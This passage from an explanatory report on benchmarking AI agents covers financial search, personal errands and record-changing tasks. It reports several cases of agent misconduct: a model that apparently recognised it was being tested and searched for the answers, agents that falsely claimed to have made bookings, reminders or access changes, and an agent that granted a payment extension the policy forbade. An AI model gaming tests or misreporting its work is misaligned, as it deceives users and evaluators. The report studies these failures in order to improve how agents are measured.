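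Most benchmarks store the text of each question with a gold answer, but LiveSearch stores the text with a short program and a matching rule. The program generates the gold answer by requesting data from a professional financial service, picking one value from the response and putting it into a fixed format.

To make the questions, the builders first call the financial service and look at real responses. Software lists the values that a program could pick out, and a language model chooses which are worth asking about and writes the questions. The model can't change which value the program selects. Another check rejects any wording that contains an absolute date, such as "September 14". Questions refer instead to "the most recent trading day", so the same question can have a new correct answer every day.

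A daily job changes the dates in each program's requests, runs all the programs and saves the results as that day's gold answers. If a program returns no data, the job leaves its question out for the day. The agent being tested cannot use the financial service. It has to find the same value in public sources, using ordinary web search and a tool for opening pages.

One question concerns the latest trading volume of Hong Kong stock 08033. The gold answer was 372,000 shares on September 14, 2026, and 50,000 on September 15, so an agent that remembered the first figure, or copied it from a leaked answer file, would have been wrong a day later. On September 16 the gold answer was still 50,000, because the service's latest trading record was from September 15. Public pages sometimes show a volume of zero for a day when nobody traded such a stock, and an agent that reports this zero has misunderstood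 "latest". As with the question about a company's latest filing, the agent has to decide which record counts as the newest.

The matching rule determines how close an answer has to be. An "exact" rule rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the gold answer and then requires the two to be equal. An "approximate" rule also accepts small relative errors and differences in rounding, and a "semantic" rule accepts a different wording with the same meaning. An answer with the wrong sign fails under every rule. A model judge applies the rule to the agent's final answer. The figures 372,000 and 50,000 are much too far apart to match under any of these rules, but rounding can hide small changes. Another stock's opening price fell from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars, and the gold answer was 0.04 both times.

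Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested six models with web search:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | 74.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |

The ranking of the models means little because LiveSearch has only about 110 usable questions on a typical day, which gives a score near 75% a standard error of about 4 points. The builders also dropped every type of question that all five models in an earlier trial had answered correctly, so agents probably do better than 75% on everyday financial lookups.

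There is stronger evidence that the models' scores don't come mostly from memory. From September 14 to 16, the gold answer changed at least once for 76 of the 109 questions available on all three days (70%). Wang, Zhao and colleagues also submitted each day's gold answers as if they were an agent's answers on the following day. These failed on 66 of the 109 questions the first time and on 68 the second, so an agent that perfectly remembered the previous day's answers would have scored just under 40%, far less than the six models scored by searching. Some of the old answers still passed because some facts rarely change. For example, one question asks for a Chinese deposit rate that had been 1.30% since January, which a model could well have learned in training.

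Even with memory excluded, the score depends on more than search. Agents that failed had usually run several searches and compared two or three pages, but then chose a figure with a slightly different definition. For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some gave 1.247%, from a site that collects data from other sources, instead of the official 1.2439%. Others estimated the value of a day's trading by multiplying the number of shares traded by the closing price, although shares change hands at many prices during a day. These agents found relevant pages but lacked knowledge of finance, or at least didn't apply it. This supports the objection that "information gathering" may not be one ability that carries over unchanged between subjects.

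### When the answer key is on the web

Fresh answers also protect a test against leaks, but most benchmarks have fixed answers that anyone can copy onto a website. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents come across such copies. They distinguish three types of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include a link that points to the benchmark, for example one with its name in the address. The agent may not open it.
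- **Question context:** the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or the article it was based on, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer:** the agent opens a page with both the question and its correct answer.

Tests reported in June 2026 used six sets of medical questions, mainly with an open agent called Tongyi Deep Research. Answers to medical exam questions are unusually easy to find online because students and publishers copy the questions onto revision sites and forums. The agent came across explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams, and about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a newer set.

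An explicit answer had a large effect when the agent found one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the agent's provisional answers just before and just after each leak:

| Question set | Leaked answers found | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19.25% | 79.45% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 56 | 17.86% | 82.14% |
| MedQA | 39 | 7.69% | 89.74% |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% |
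| Medbullets | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 5 | 20% | 100% |

The figures before the leak understate the agent's accuracy, because a step without a provisional answer counted as wrong. Some agents would also have found the answer a few steps later without help. Still, a jump from 19% to 79% within one step is hard to explain without the leak. The effect varied. The paper's text reports accuracy above 95% after a leaked answer, regardless of question difficulty, but its results for one group of 22 MedXpertQA questions with leaked answers show 72.73%.

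The effect on a whole benchmark's score is much harder to estimate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches their result for 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The agent scored 24.83% on all 149 questions and 20.78% on the 77 where no link to a benchmark appeared, a gap of about 4 percentage points.

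Attributing this gap to contamination assumes that the questions with and without leaks were equally hard. The paper's own figures give reasons to doubt that. The agent met an explicit answer on only three of the 149 questions and got all three right. Leaving those three out lowers the score from 24.83% to 23.3%, a drop of 1.5 points rather than 4. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on questions without any link to a benchmark (90.24%) than on all questions (87.34%), which is the opposite of what leaks should cause. More likely, harder questions lead to longer searches, and longer searches turn up more of these links. A better test would run the agent on the same questions twice, once with the leaking pages blocked.

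Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much, either. On 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer in 60 cases. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so leaks could have added very little to its score, although they would make that score useless as evidence of search ability.

Anthropic's correction to its BrowseComp scores gives some idea of the size of the problem. According to the changelog in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check of the model's runs found three more questions that a single agent had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several agents worked together, the check found 11 such questions. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaks blocked, and the agents still solved eight, so the multi-agent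 score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Both corrections come to three questions, or about 0.24 points. This is small compared with the 1.8 to 5.3 points that developers gained by using several agents, but it is a third of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It is also a minimum, because the correction only includes cases that the new check caught and the old one missed. Marking every leaked answer as wrong can be too harsh, though, since most of those 11 questions in the run with several agents were within the agents' abilities.

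Agents can find leaked answers by accident or on purpose. The news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested and looked for the answers.

### Live web or frozen collection

Blocking known websites reduces leaks, but new copies of a benchmark can appear anywhere on the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents in a closed environment where they all search the same material. BrowseComp-Plus does this for questions like BrowseComp's, using a fixed collection of human-checked documents. If two agents search the same collection with the same search tool, a difference in their scores can't come from a better search engine.

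Researchers cannot control the live web in this way. Allabadi and colleagues found that the same query returned pages in a different order each time, so their agent sent each query several times and kept the pages that came up most often. In the LiveSearch tests, the tool for opening pages stopped working on September 15, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues left that day out when they compared agents over time.

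Their comparison of September 14 and 16 shows that an agent's total score on a live test can stay the same while its individual results change. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions correctly on each day, although 11 answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. Some of this is expected when gold answers change. But on the 29 questions whose gold answer stayed the same, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from right to wrong on six and from wrong to right on none. Kimi K3 lost three of these questions and GLM-5.3 lost five, and neither gained any. Each agent ran only once per day, so the cause could be changes on the web or the agents' own variation from run to run. A tester could rule out the web by using a frozen collection.

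A frozen, checked collection leaves out much of what makes real search difficult, such as outdated copies, pages that fail to load and sites that contradict each other. It also can't contain today's facts, so "the company's latest filing" means the newest document in the collection, and the task becomes information retrieval instead of real-time search.

A frozen collection doesn't stop models from answering from memory, because its contents get older while new models train on more recent data. It also doesn't exclude leaked answers if the test's builders drew their questions from the same source. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test whose builders wrote the questions from PubMed articles.

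Whether to test on a frozen collection or the live web depends on what the score is for. A developer checking whether a new version of an agent searches better than the old one needs a frozen collection, because random changes in the web could hide the improvement if they shift the score by even a few points. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent for today's share prices needs a test on the live web, with several runs on several days.

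## Personal life tasks: unstated wishes and tasks drawn from real requests

Personal life tasks, such as ordering a meal, renting a flat and planning a holiday, have few steps in common, but the agent usually knows only part of what the user wants. The user may leave some wishes out of the request, change others halfway through, or want things that conflict.

### Dinner for six

Suppose a user writes, "Find somewhere nice for dinner on Saturday. There are six of us, and it shouldn't be too expensive." She has £150 in mind for the whole table. One guest is allergic to peanuts, which she mentioned two weeks ago when the agent ordered a birthday cake for her. The request has at least four parts:

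| Part | What the agent has to do | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Find out what sum she has in mind, and whether it is per person | Asking |
| Allergy | Recall it from the conversation about the cake | Remembering |
| Restaurants | Find places with a free table for six, and check their menus and prices | Searching |
| Decision | Weigh a well-reviewed restaurant at £190 against a plainer one at £140 | Choosing |

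Small changes to the request change what it tests. The agent no longer has to remember the user's allergy if she mentions it in her message, and it has to ask if she has never mentioned it. Du, Li and Zhang (2026), in *EComAgentBench*, vary this across 662 shopping tasks, in which a wish may be implied in the request, recorded in a profile, or revealed only when the agent asks the right question. They object to benchmarks that give the agent every wish at the start and mark only its final choice, because that mark can't show which wish the agent missed.

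A personal life score is a mixture of these four abilities, and the benchmark's builders decide the proportions.

### VitaBench: several errands in one conversation

*VitaBench* (LongCat team, 2025) contains 400 tasks of this kind. The team is part of Meituan, a Chinese company that delivers food and takes bookings for restaurants and hotels. The team merged several real user requests into each task and based the users on anonymised customer profiles. Three hundred tasks stay within one area (delivery, in-store services such as restaurant bookings, or travel), and 100 combine areas.

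Each task has its own database, typically with 5 to 20 businesses, and only a few of the options meet all the user's requirements. The agent can see parts of the user's profile but not dietary restrictions, which it has to infer from past orders or from the user's answers. GPT-4.1 plays the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marks the run against a rubric, and the agent passes only if it meets every item. On one set of runs, the judge agreed with human markers on 95% of tasks when it had the rubric, but on only 22% when it didn't. Without the rubric, it passed 91% of the runs.

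OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on the combined tasks, averaging 30.0% over four attempts at each task. It solved 61% of them at least once but 6% all four times. On tasks limited to a single area, its average across the three areas was 48.3%. The LongCat team attributes the lower score on combined tasks to the larger choice of tools and the difficulty of coordinating different areas.

The combined tasks are also longer, however. The team counted the "reasoning points" in each task, meaning the places where the agent has to work something out. Suppose an agent gets each point right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and fails the task if it gets any of them wrong. For a task with n points, its chance of success is 0.9^n. The last column below shows this figure for the average number of points in each area:

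| Area | Tools | Reasoning points per task | o3's score | 0.9^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-store services | 24 | 5.6 | 53.5% | 55% |
| Delivery | 20 | 7.4 | 53.5% | 46% |
| Travel | 38 | 9.7 | 37.8% | 36% |
| Combined areas | 66 | 10.3 | 30.0% | 34% |

The fit is rough, and the 90% rate suits o3 but not weaker models. But it shows that an agent equally good at every step in every area could still score about 20 points lower in travel than in in-store services because the travel tasks have more steps. The number of tools rises too, so we can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more tools using these four rows. A tester could separate them by giving the agent all 66 tools for the single-area tasks.

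One printed run resembles the dinner example. A family of six wants lunch near the port of Dalian before a cruise, at a restaurant that suits children and elderly people. They also need a walking cane and adult nappies delivered to the restaurant, and a first-class train ticket for an aunt who should arrive before eleven. The agent found a restaurant, booked a table for noon, ordered the supplies and bought a ticket for a train arriving at 10:47.

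The agent also told the user that it had noted his wish to sit near the accessible path. But its booking call contained only the restaurant, the time, the number of guests and the user's identifier, so the restaurant never received the request. Later the agent promised six reminders without calling any tool to set them. A check of the bookings alone would miss both problems, although the family would notice them on the day.

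All the models in these results date from 2025 or earlier, so 30% is no longer a guide to what the best agents can do. A more recent figure comes from VibeLifeBench, which has 200 tasks that run over several weeks, in areas such as fitness, renting and shopping. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the benchmark, an average of 32.5% over three runs, according to the Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低* (August 2026). The two benchmarks have different tasks and rules, so the similar scores don't mean that agents haven't improved.

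### What the simulated user adds to the score

A benchmark with a simulated user measures two models at once, and the simulated user's behaviour can raise or lower the agent's score.

A simulated user may reveal too much. In VitaBench, the LongCat team instructed the simulated user to reveal its wishes gradually, but also to mention every detail of its instructions at some point, whether or not the agent asks. An agent that never asks a question will therefore still learn most of what the user wants. The exceptions are facts in the user's profile, such as a dietary restriction, which the simulated user is not instructed to volunteer. VitaBench therefore mostly tests whether an agent can keep track of wishes that arrive one at a time, and only a smaller part tests whether it knows what to ask.

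The Dalian run also shows a simulated user drifting from its role. Its profile described a cold man of few words, and its rules forbade it to add new needs. Yet when the agent offered extra help, the simulated user accepted a taxi route, a text message for the aunt and a series of reminders, none of which were in its instructions. These extras took up about the last quarter of the conversation. The simulated user also first allowed two separate delivery orders, then insisted on one. Real people change their minds too, but nobody had planned this change, so another agent attempting the same task might get a more consistent user.

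Some of the simulated user's mistakes make the agent fail. The LongCat team sorted 76 unmet rubric items from runs by Claude Opus 4.1 and traced seven (9.2%) to the simulated user. Six came from the agent's handling of the conversation, such as not clarifying an ambiguous wish, and the other 63 were errors in reasoning or in using tools. In this sample, the simulated user therefore caused about as many failures as the conversational weaknesses it was meant to expose. Two annotators had rated it 9.48 out of 10 for following its instructions, but a single mistake in a long conversation can still fail a task when the agent has to meet every rubric item.

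The choice of model for the user can change scores much more than this. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, tested one agent, GPT-4.1, on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer:

| Model playing the customer | Shop tasks solved | Airline tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.8% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3-70b | 64.0% | 56.0% |
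| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.1% | 42.0% |

The shop scores differ by up to 26 points, nearly three times the 9 points that Caban reports. With 114 shop tasks, chance alone is very unlikely to produce that difference. The airline scores differ by up to 14 points, but this range is less certain because there are only 50 airline tasks. With GPT-5 as the customer, the agent got its highest shop score, but its airline score ranked fourth of six. Testers therefore can't correct for a lenient customer by subtracting a fixed number of points. The gap between the agent's shop and airline scores also varies with the customer, from 29 points with GPT-5 to 7 with GPT-5-mini.

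Part of the trouble is that models overact. Zhu and colleagues found that a direction such as "you are an angry customer" can produce stage directions and oddly well-organised complaints. When they removed such directions from the shop tasks, the average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, but the rates still varied just as widely between customers.

They then tried to make the simulated customers more realistic, using profiles of how 7,275 real people write to chatbots. A model judge found that customers without a profile matched the real person's writing style in only 6% of conversations, because models write long, tidy sentences by default. Customers with a profile matched it in 26%. On average, the more realistic customers lowered the agent's success by a little over 3 points in both areas. But the effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on the model, so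 the average is weak evidence that real people are harder to serve. Zhu and colleagues also cite a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 people, in which more capable models did not imitate people more faithfully. Replacing an old simulated user with a newer model may therefore change the scores without making them more accurate.

### LifeSearch: guessing what the user wants

Some personal questions are also search tasks. In one task from *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a user choosing between two American universities asks for their fees and their admitted students' test scores, including the midpoint of the middle range. The rubric contains requirements that the user never stated. The answer should have a table with one row per university and calculate the midpoint from the two ends of the range instead of copying a published median.

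The agent has to guess such wishes because nobody is there to answer its questions. If it asks one, the run can end without a report. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, both sometimes failed this way. The agents had been told never to ask for help, so these failures partly show that the models ignored an instruction. But asking questions would help with the dinner request, where checking the budget is a sensible first step. Training a model to ask more questions could therefore raise its score on EComAgentBench and lower it on LifeSearch.

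Wang, Jin and colleagues tested 12 agents in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 63.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 56.1%, and the other ten scored below 50%. Each score is the average share of the rubric's weighted requirements that the agent met, not the share of tasks it solved. The judge agreed with human markers on 84% of individual requirements. Its errors partly cancel out over some 4,000 requirements, and for seven of the agents the benchmark's ranking was close to a human ranking of their reports.

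However, the overall score mostly measures work tasks. The benchmark has 203 tasks in seven areas, including company research, academic literature and financial markets, and only nine tasks are in the "everyday facts" area. GPT-5.6 Sol had its lowest area score on those nine (58.3%), while Gemini-3.6-Flash had its highest (44.5%, against 34.7% overall). Nine tasks are too few to conclude that Gemini is relatively good at everyday questions, because a single report going from meeting no requirements to meeting all of them would move the area score by 11 points.

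### ShellBench: the right restaurant and a failed task

ShellBench, launched on November 24, 2026, gives agents errands such as booking venues, reconciling expenses and answering long email threads. The OpenClaw Foundation, named after an open-source personal assistant, made it with several partners. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results, which appeared before the full paper. The makers ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks, totaling 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. These gaps are about one task in a hundred, so they hardly support a ranking.

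In one task, agents plan a dinner party. They chose the correct restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%) but met every requirement in only 152 (29%). The first figure would matter more to a host who just wants a table, and the second to someone who has to justify the cost to a treasurer. When agents failed, they had most often left out the files that supported the budget and timing. Omissions of this kind made up 51% of all failures in the benchmark.

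Many requirements concern safety, which here includes ordinary consideration for the user as well as protection against leaks and fraud. Agents failed at least one safety check in 15.7% of runs. Even among the 26,151 runs with entirely correct results, about one in ten broke a safety requirement. In one task, agents failed to account properly for a child's school pickup 79.5% of the time. The pickup is a typical unstated wish, because a parent who asks for a new schedule assumes that somebody will still collect the child.

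Over three attempts at each task under identical conditions, GPT-6 Astra solved 48.8% of tasks every time and 75.1% at least once. It therefore failed about a quarter of the tasks on every attempt, and its results varied on another quarter. A user can't tell beforehand which group a task belongs to. Trying again may help with the tasks where results vary, but only if the user notices that the first attempt failed.

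### Whether the tasks stand for what people ask

Even perfect scoring of dinner bookings would reveal little about personal assistants if people rarely asked for them. This is a question of content validity, and it depends on where the tasks come from. *WildClawBench* contains 60 invented tasks for the OpenClaw assistant, such as clipping the goals from a football match and negotiating a meeting time by email. *ShellBench* bases its 100 tasks on more than 10 million anonymised interactions. The best scores are close, at 67.2% on *WildClawBench* and 62.5% on *ShellBench*, but this doesn't show that the invented tasks are realistic. Testing that would require comparing how often each kind of task occurs in the benchmark and in real use.

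Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, studied the logs of real users and found three habits that make requests difficult. People combine several simple wishes in one message, leave out what they have said before, and switch between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions and chatting. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, is based on these habits, but its wording and particular wishes don't come from real users. Language models wrote the conversations, using samples from the logs as examples, and people then checked every tool call.

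The benchmark has 256 conversations with four tasks each. None of the 57 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, got all four tasks right in more than 15% of conversations. The best model, Gemini-2.0-Thinking, did so in 14.45% of conversations and solved 61.04% of the individual tasks. If its successes were independent, it would complete 0.6104^4, or 13.9%, of the conversations. Its low score on whole conversations is therefore about what one would expect from its accuracy on individual tasks, even without any special weakness in long conversations.

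The individual tasks are better evidence about unstated wishes. Gemini-2.0-Thinking solved 78% of the tasks that came first in a conversation and 50% of those that came fourth, which depend more on what the user has already said. When the agent should have asked for missing information, Gemini-2.0-Thinking did so 52% of the time and GPT-5 32%. Models often called a tool instead. Yu and colleagues chose prepared conversations partly because they consider simulated users too flawless and too unstable. But in a prepared conversation, the user's next message can't respond to what the agent has just done.

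Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) began *LiveAgentBench* with questions that people had posted on forums and social media, such as Quora and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu. They removed questions that a model could answer with a simple search or without tools. Most of the remaining questions were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them until each had a single answer that would not change over time. Where a category had no suitable question, the annotators wrote one from their own experience. The benchmark has 374 tasks, and Li, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting put unnatural details into some of them.

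The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, solved 35.29% of these tasks in 2025, and people solved 69.25%. In the "daily life" category, the scores were 31% and 74%. The builders had removed the easy questions, so these scores don't show what share of everyday requests agents could handle. Even before that, the collection was probably harder than everyday requests, because people tend to post a question publicly when they can't easily find the answer themselves.

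The narrowing is easiest to follow in RealReplicaBench, although its tasks involve running an online shop rather than personal life. According to 数字生命卡兹克, a team at Alibaba's international trading site began with about 1.6 million conversations between merchants and an agent. The team extracted 200,000 workflows from these, grouped them into about 2,000 with high commercial value, and kept the 107 that it could reproduce and mark reliably. Claude Opus 5 solved 65 of them (60.75%).

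The surviving tasks aren't simple. In one, a purchasing manager returns to about 300 emails and needs the cheapest qualified supplier out of 20, while the requirements are scattered over ten messages and change along the way. But the success rate on 107 tasks describes the 2,000 workflows only if the two sets are similarly difficult. If s is the share of workflows that survived the filter, then:

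overall success rate = s × (rate on kept workflows) + (1 − s) × (rate on dropped workflows)

Here s is about 5%. Claude Opus 5's overall rate would be 3% if it failed every dropped workflow and 98% if it solved them all. Neither extreme is plausible, and many of the dropped workflows may closely resemble the ones the team kept, but the overall rate depends almost entirely on how close that resemblance is. The team could check this by letting agents attempt a random sample of the dropped workflows and asking merchants to judge the results.

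We have reason to expect a difference because requests that depend on taste or a shared past tend to be hard to reproduce or to mark. A task is easy to reproduce if it needs no live website or private history, and easy to mark if its result is a record or a number. Wang, Jin and colleagues, for example, filtered out questions like "Why has X become more expensive recently?", because the user has a particular event in mind and doesn't name it. This was reasonable, since markers couldn't have agreed on the answer. But people making personal requests typically assume that the agent knows what they are referring to.

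The dinner request would change in a similar way. "Somewhere nice" has no gold answer, so an annotator might replace it with "the highest-rated restaurant within two kilometres that has a peanut-free menu and costs less than £25 per person". Every agent can then attempt the same task, and a program can mark it. The rewritten task still tests search, but it no longer tests whether the agent asks about the budget, remembers the allergy or can judge which restaurant is nice, because the request specifies all three.

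Rubrics can recover some of what the filter removes. For recommendations, Wang, Jin and colleagues accept any option that satisfies the user's constraints, and their rubrics give credit for comparing the alternatives carefully. A judge could score an agent's handling of the original dinner request this way by checking that it asked about the budget, took the allergy into account and explained why it preferred one restaurant. The score would still not measure whether the six guests enjoyed their evening, which only they could report.

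## Application manipulation: changing records and leaving the rest alone

A task counts as application manipulation if the agent has to change something outside the conversation, such as a booking, a file or a customer's address. A wrong change takes effect before the agent reports back, whereas a wrong answer to a search question does no harm until somebody relies on it. The agent's report doesn't prove that anything changed. In the Dalian run, the agent promised six reminders and set none. A scorer therefore has to inspect the records to check whether the agent made the requested change and left everything else alone.

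### A quiet room

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. To make side effects visible, suppose that the guest also has a second booking, for a family holiday, which should stay as it is. The table shows the records before the run and after three possible runs:

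| Record | Before | Correct run | Run with a side effect | Run that only reports success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking, special requests | None | Quiet room | Quiet room | None |
| Second booking, special requests | Adjoining rooms | Adjoining rooms | Quiet room | Adjoining rooms |
| Support ticket | Open | Solved | Solved | Open |

The agent could end all three runs with "I've added your request for a quiet room", and a scorer that reads only that sentence would pass them all. A check of named fields covers the first booking and the ticket. It fails the run that only reports success, but it passes the run with a side effect because it doesn't cover the second booking. A full comparison checks every record against what a correct run would leave, so it passes only the correct run.

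Microsoft publishes both kinds of check for the quiet-room task. One tests whether the booking contains the request and the ticket has the right status. The other compares two hashes, short codes computed from a whole database, one for the records the agent left and one for the expected records. A change to any record changes the hash, so this check catches the overwritten family booking even if nobody predicted that mistake.

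A full comparison can be too strict. If the agent writes "quiet room, far from the lift" and the expected record is worded differently, the hashes differ even though the hotel would understand both. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists scripts that reject valid alternatives among the faults that distort scores. Checks can also be too loose. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of long desktop tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the check covers only the places along the way, a driving route also passes.

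Some requirements can't be checked from the records. In the hotel task, the agent must tell the guest that a quiet room depends on availability, and a model judge answers yes or no on whether it did.

### τ-bench and the written policy

The shop in τ-bench has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has seven tools that change records, and a written policy sets out when it may use them. One rule is that it can exchange items from an order only once, so it has to find out everything the customer wants to exchange before it calls the tool. The software enforces some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to follow the others on its own.

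In one task, a simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both savings. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else and give her the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

An agent can pass and still break the policy. The policy requires it to get the customer's explicit confirmation before making a return, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that skips this step leaves the same records as one that asks.

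In results from June 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but just under 25% eight times in a row. The gap between these figures reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. A task that GPT-4o solved 80% of the time has only a 17% chance (0.8^8) of eight successes in a row, so to average nearly 25%, it must have solved some tasks more than 80% of the time.

Yao and colleagues also sorted 36 of GPT-4o's failures by type. In 55% of them the agent used a wrong value in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, in 25% it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in 19% it did only part of the job. For example, one customer wanted to correct the address in all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

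*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have tools of their own. If a customer's mobile data stops working, the agent might enable roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off flight mode on the phone. In June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the phone tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the phone tasks. When the agent controlled the customer's phone directly, scores rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, so a good part of the difficulty came from having to guide another person.

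The phone tasks check state more loosely than the shop tasks, testing only stated conditions such as whether the customer's service is connected. This allows for different repairs, but an agent can also pass if it restores the connection and changes an unrelated setting. The simulated customers are more reliable in the phone tasks because the state of the simulated phone determines what they can report. They made errors in 16% of phone conversations, compared with 40% of shop conversations.

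These τ²-bench scores come from models several generations old, so they are a baseline rather than a guide to current agents. ThinkingBox tests models from 2026 on the same kind of work.

### ThinkingBox: twenty attempts at every task

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents 507 tasks from five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, an online bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's staff support. Each attempt gets its own copy of the tools and records, so changes made in one attempt don't affect another. The simulated user gives further details only when the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the final records with the expected ones, and in 30 tasks a model judge also checks the agent's last message. The agent has to pass every check.

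When a task should end in a refusal, an agent may leave the right records by doing nothing. Reviewers therefore made sure that each task's check fails an agent that does nothing.

The revised results, from autumn 2026, cover 18 models with 20 attempts at each task. Four of them show how much an average can hide:

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
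|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average score, but GPT-6 Astra gets the same result every time on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi K3's results vary on four fifths of them. Kimi K3 is the better choice if someone checks each result and can rerun the task. A company that can't check results would do better with GPT-6 Astra, provided it can tell which kinds of task the agent always gets right.

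These counts are easier to compare than the published pass^20 scores, because the formula behind those scores changed. Microsoft first gave GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 25.25%, or 128 of 507 tasks. The revised paper gives 30.62% for the same counts, because it raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. A task solved 19 times out of 20 then adds 0.36 of a success (0.95^20) instead of nothing. Li, Ko and colleagues chose this method because the standard formula gives zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

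They also measured how often a failed run looks finished. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 failed. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent had called a tool that changes records and had ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no error message. A scorer that relied on these three signs would have wrongly passed 53,697 runs, more than the 41,827 that succeeded. Not all of these runs contained a false claim, since an agent can end normally after admitting that it couldn't finish.

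Some of the claims were false. In one run, an employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access. The agent should have removed the old access and then granted the new access. Instead it told the employee, "I've updated your access accordingly."

Of the failed runs, 43% had side effects, such as duplicate records or changes to unrelated ones, and 25% lacked an expected change. These figures overlap because many runs had several faults. A wrong change doesn't always produce an error message. For example, an agent handling insurance read that a customer had already received two payment extensions, the maximum for her, and granted a third. Every tool call worked, and only comparing the records revealed the mistake.

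Other failures might not have bothered the customer. In one run, a customer asked for an update on her ticket about a missing parcel, the agent gave her one, and she answered, "Thanks, that solves it." The run failed because the shop's policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold during the carrier's investigation. A ThinkingBox score therefore measures whether an agent follows a company's procedures as well as whether it helps the customer. What the agent tells the customer mostly doesn't affect the score, since 477 of the tasks have no check of the last message.

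Scores also differ widely between the five organisations. Claude Opus 5 solved 81% of the shop tasks but only 50% of the hotel tasks. The hotel tasks need twice as many actions on average (8.8 against 4.4), and the hotel's policy is nearly four times as long. The number of actions doesn't explain the low scores on car insurance, where tasks need only 4.7 actions on average but the 14 models in the main comparison averaged 33%, against 59% in the shop. Li, Ko and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with the standard procedures of online shops. An overall score for application manipulation therefore depends heavily on which organisations the test includes.

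### Through a programming interface or through the screen

The agents in τ-bench and ThinkingBox use the software through a programming interface, by making tool calls. Other agents use the screen, as a person would. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that receive screenshots and respond by clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging. To move a dentist appointment, such an agent opens the calendar, finds the appointment in the screenshot, clicks on its position, and looks at a new screenshot to see what happened.

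An agent that uses the screen can work with almost any software, while an agent that uses programming interfaces can work only with software that somebody has connected to it. But the screen also gives the agent more ways to cause side effects, because a misplaced click can press any button in view. An agent with seven tools for changing records can make only seven kinds of change.

Published scores can't settle which route works better, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways:

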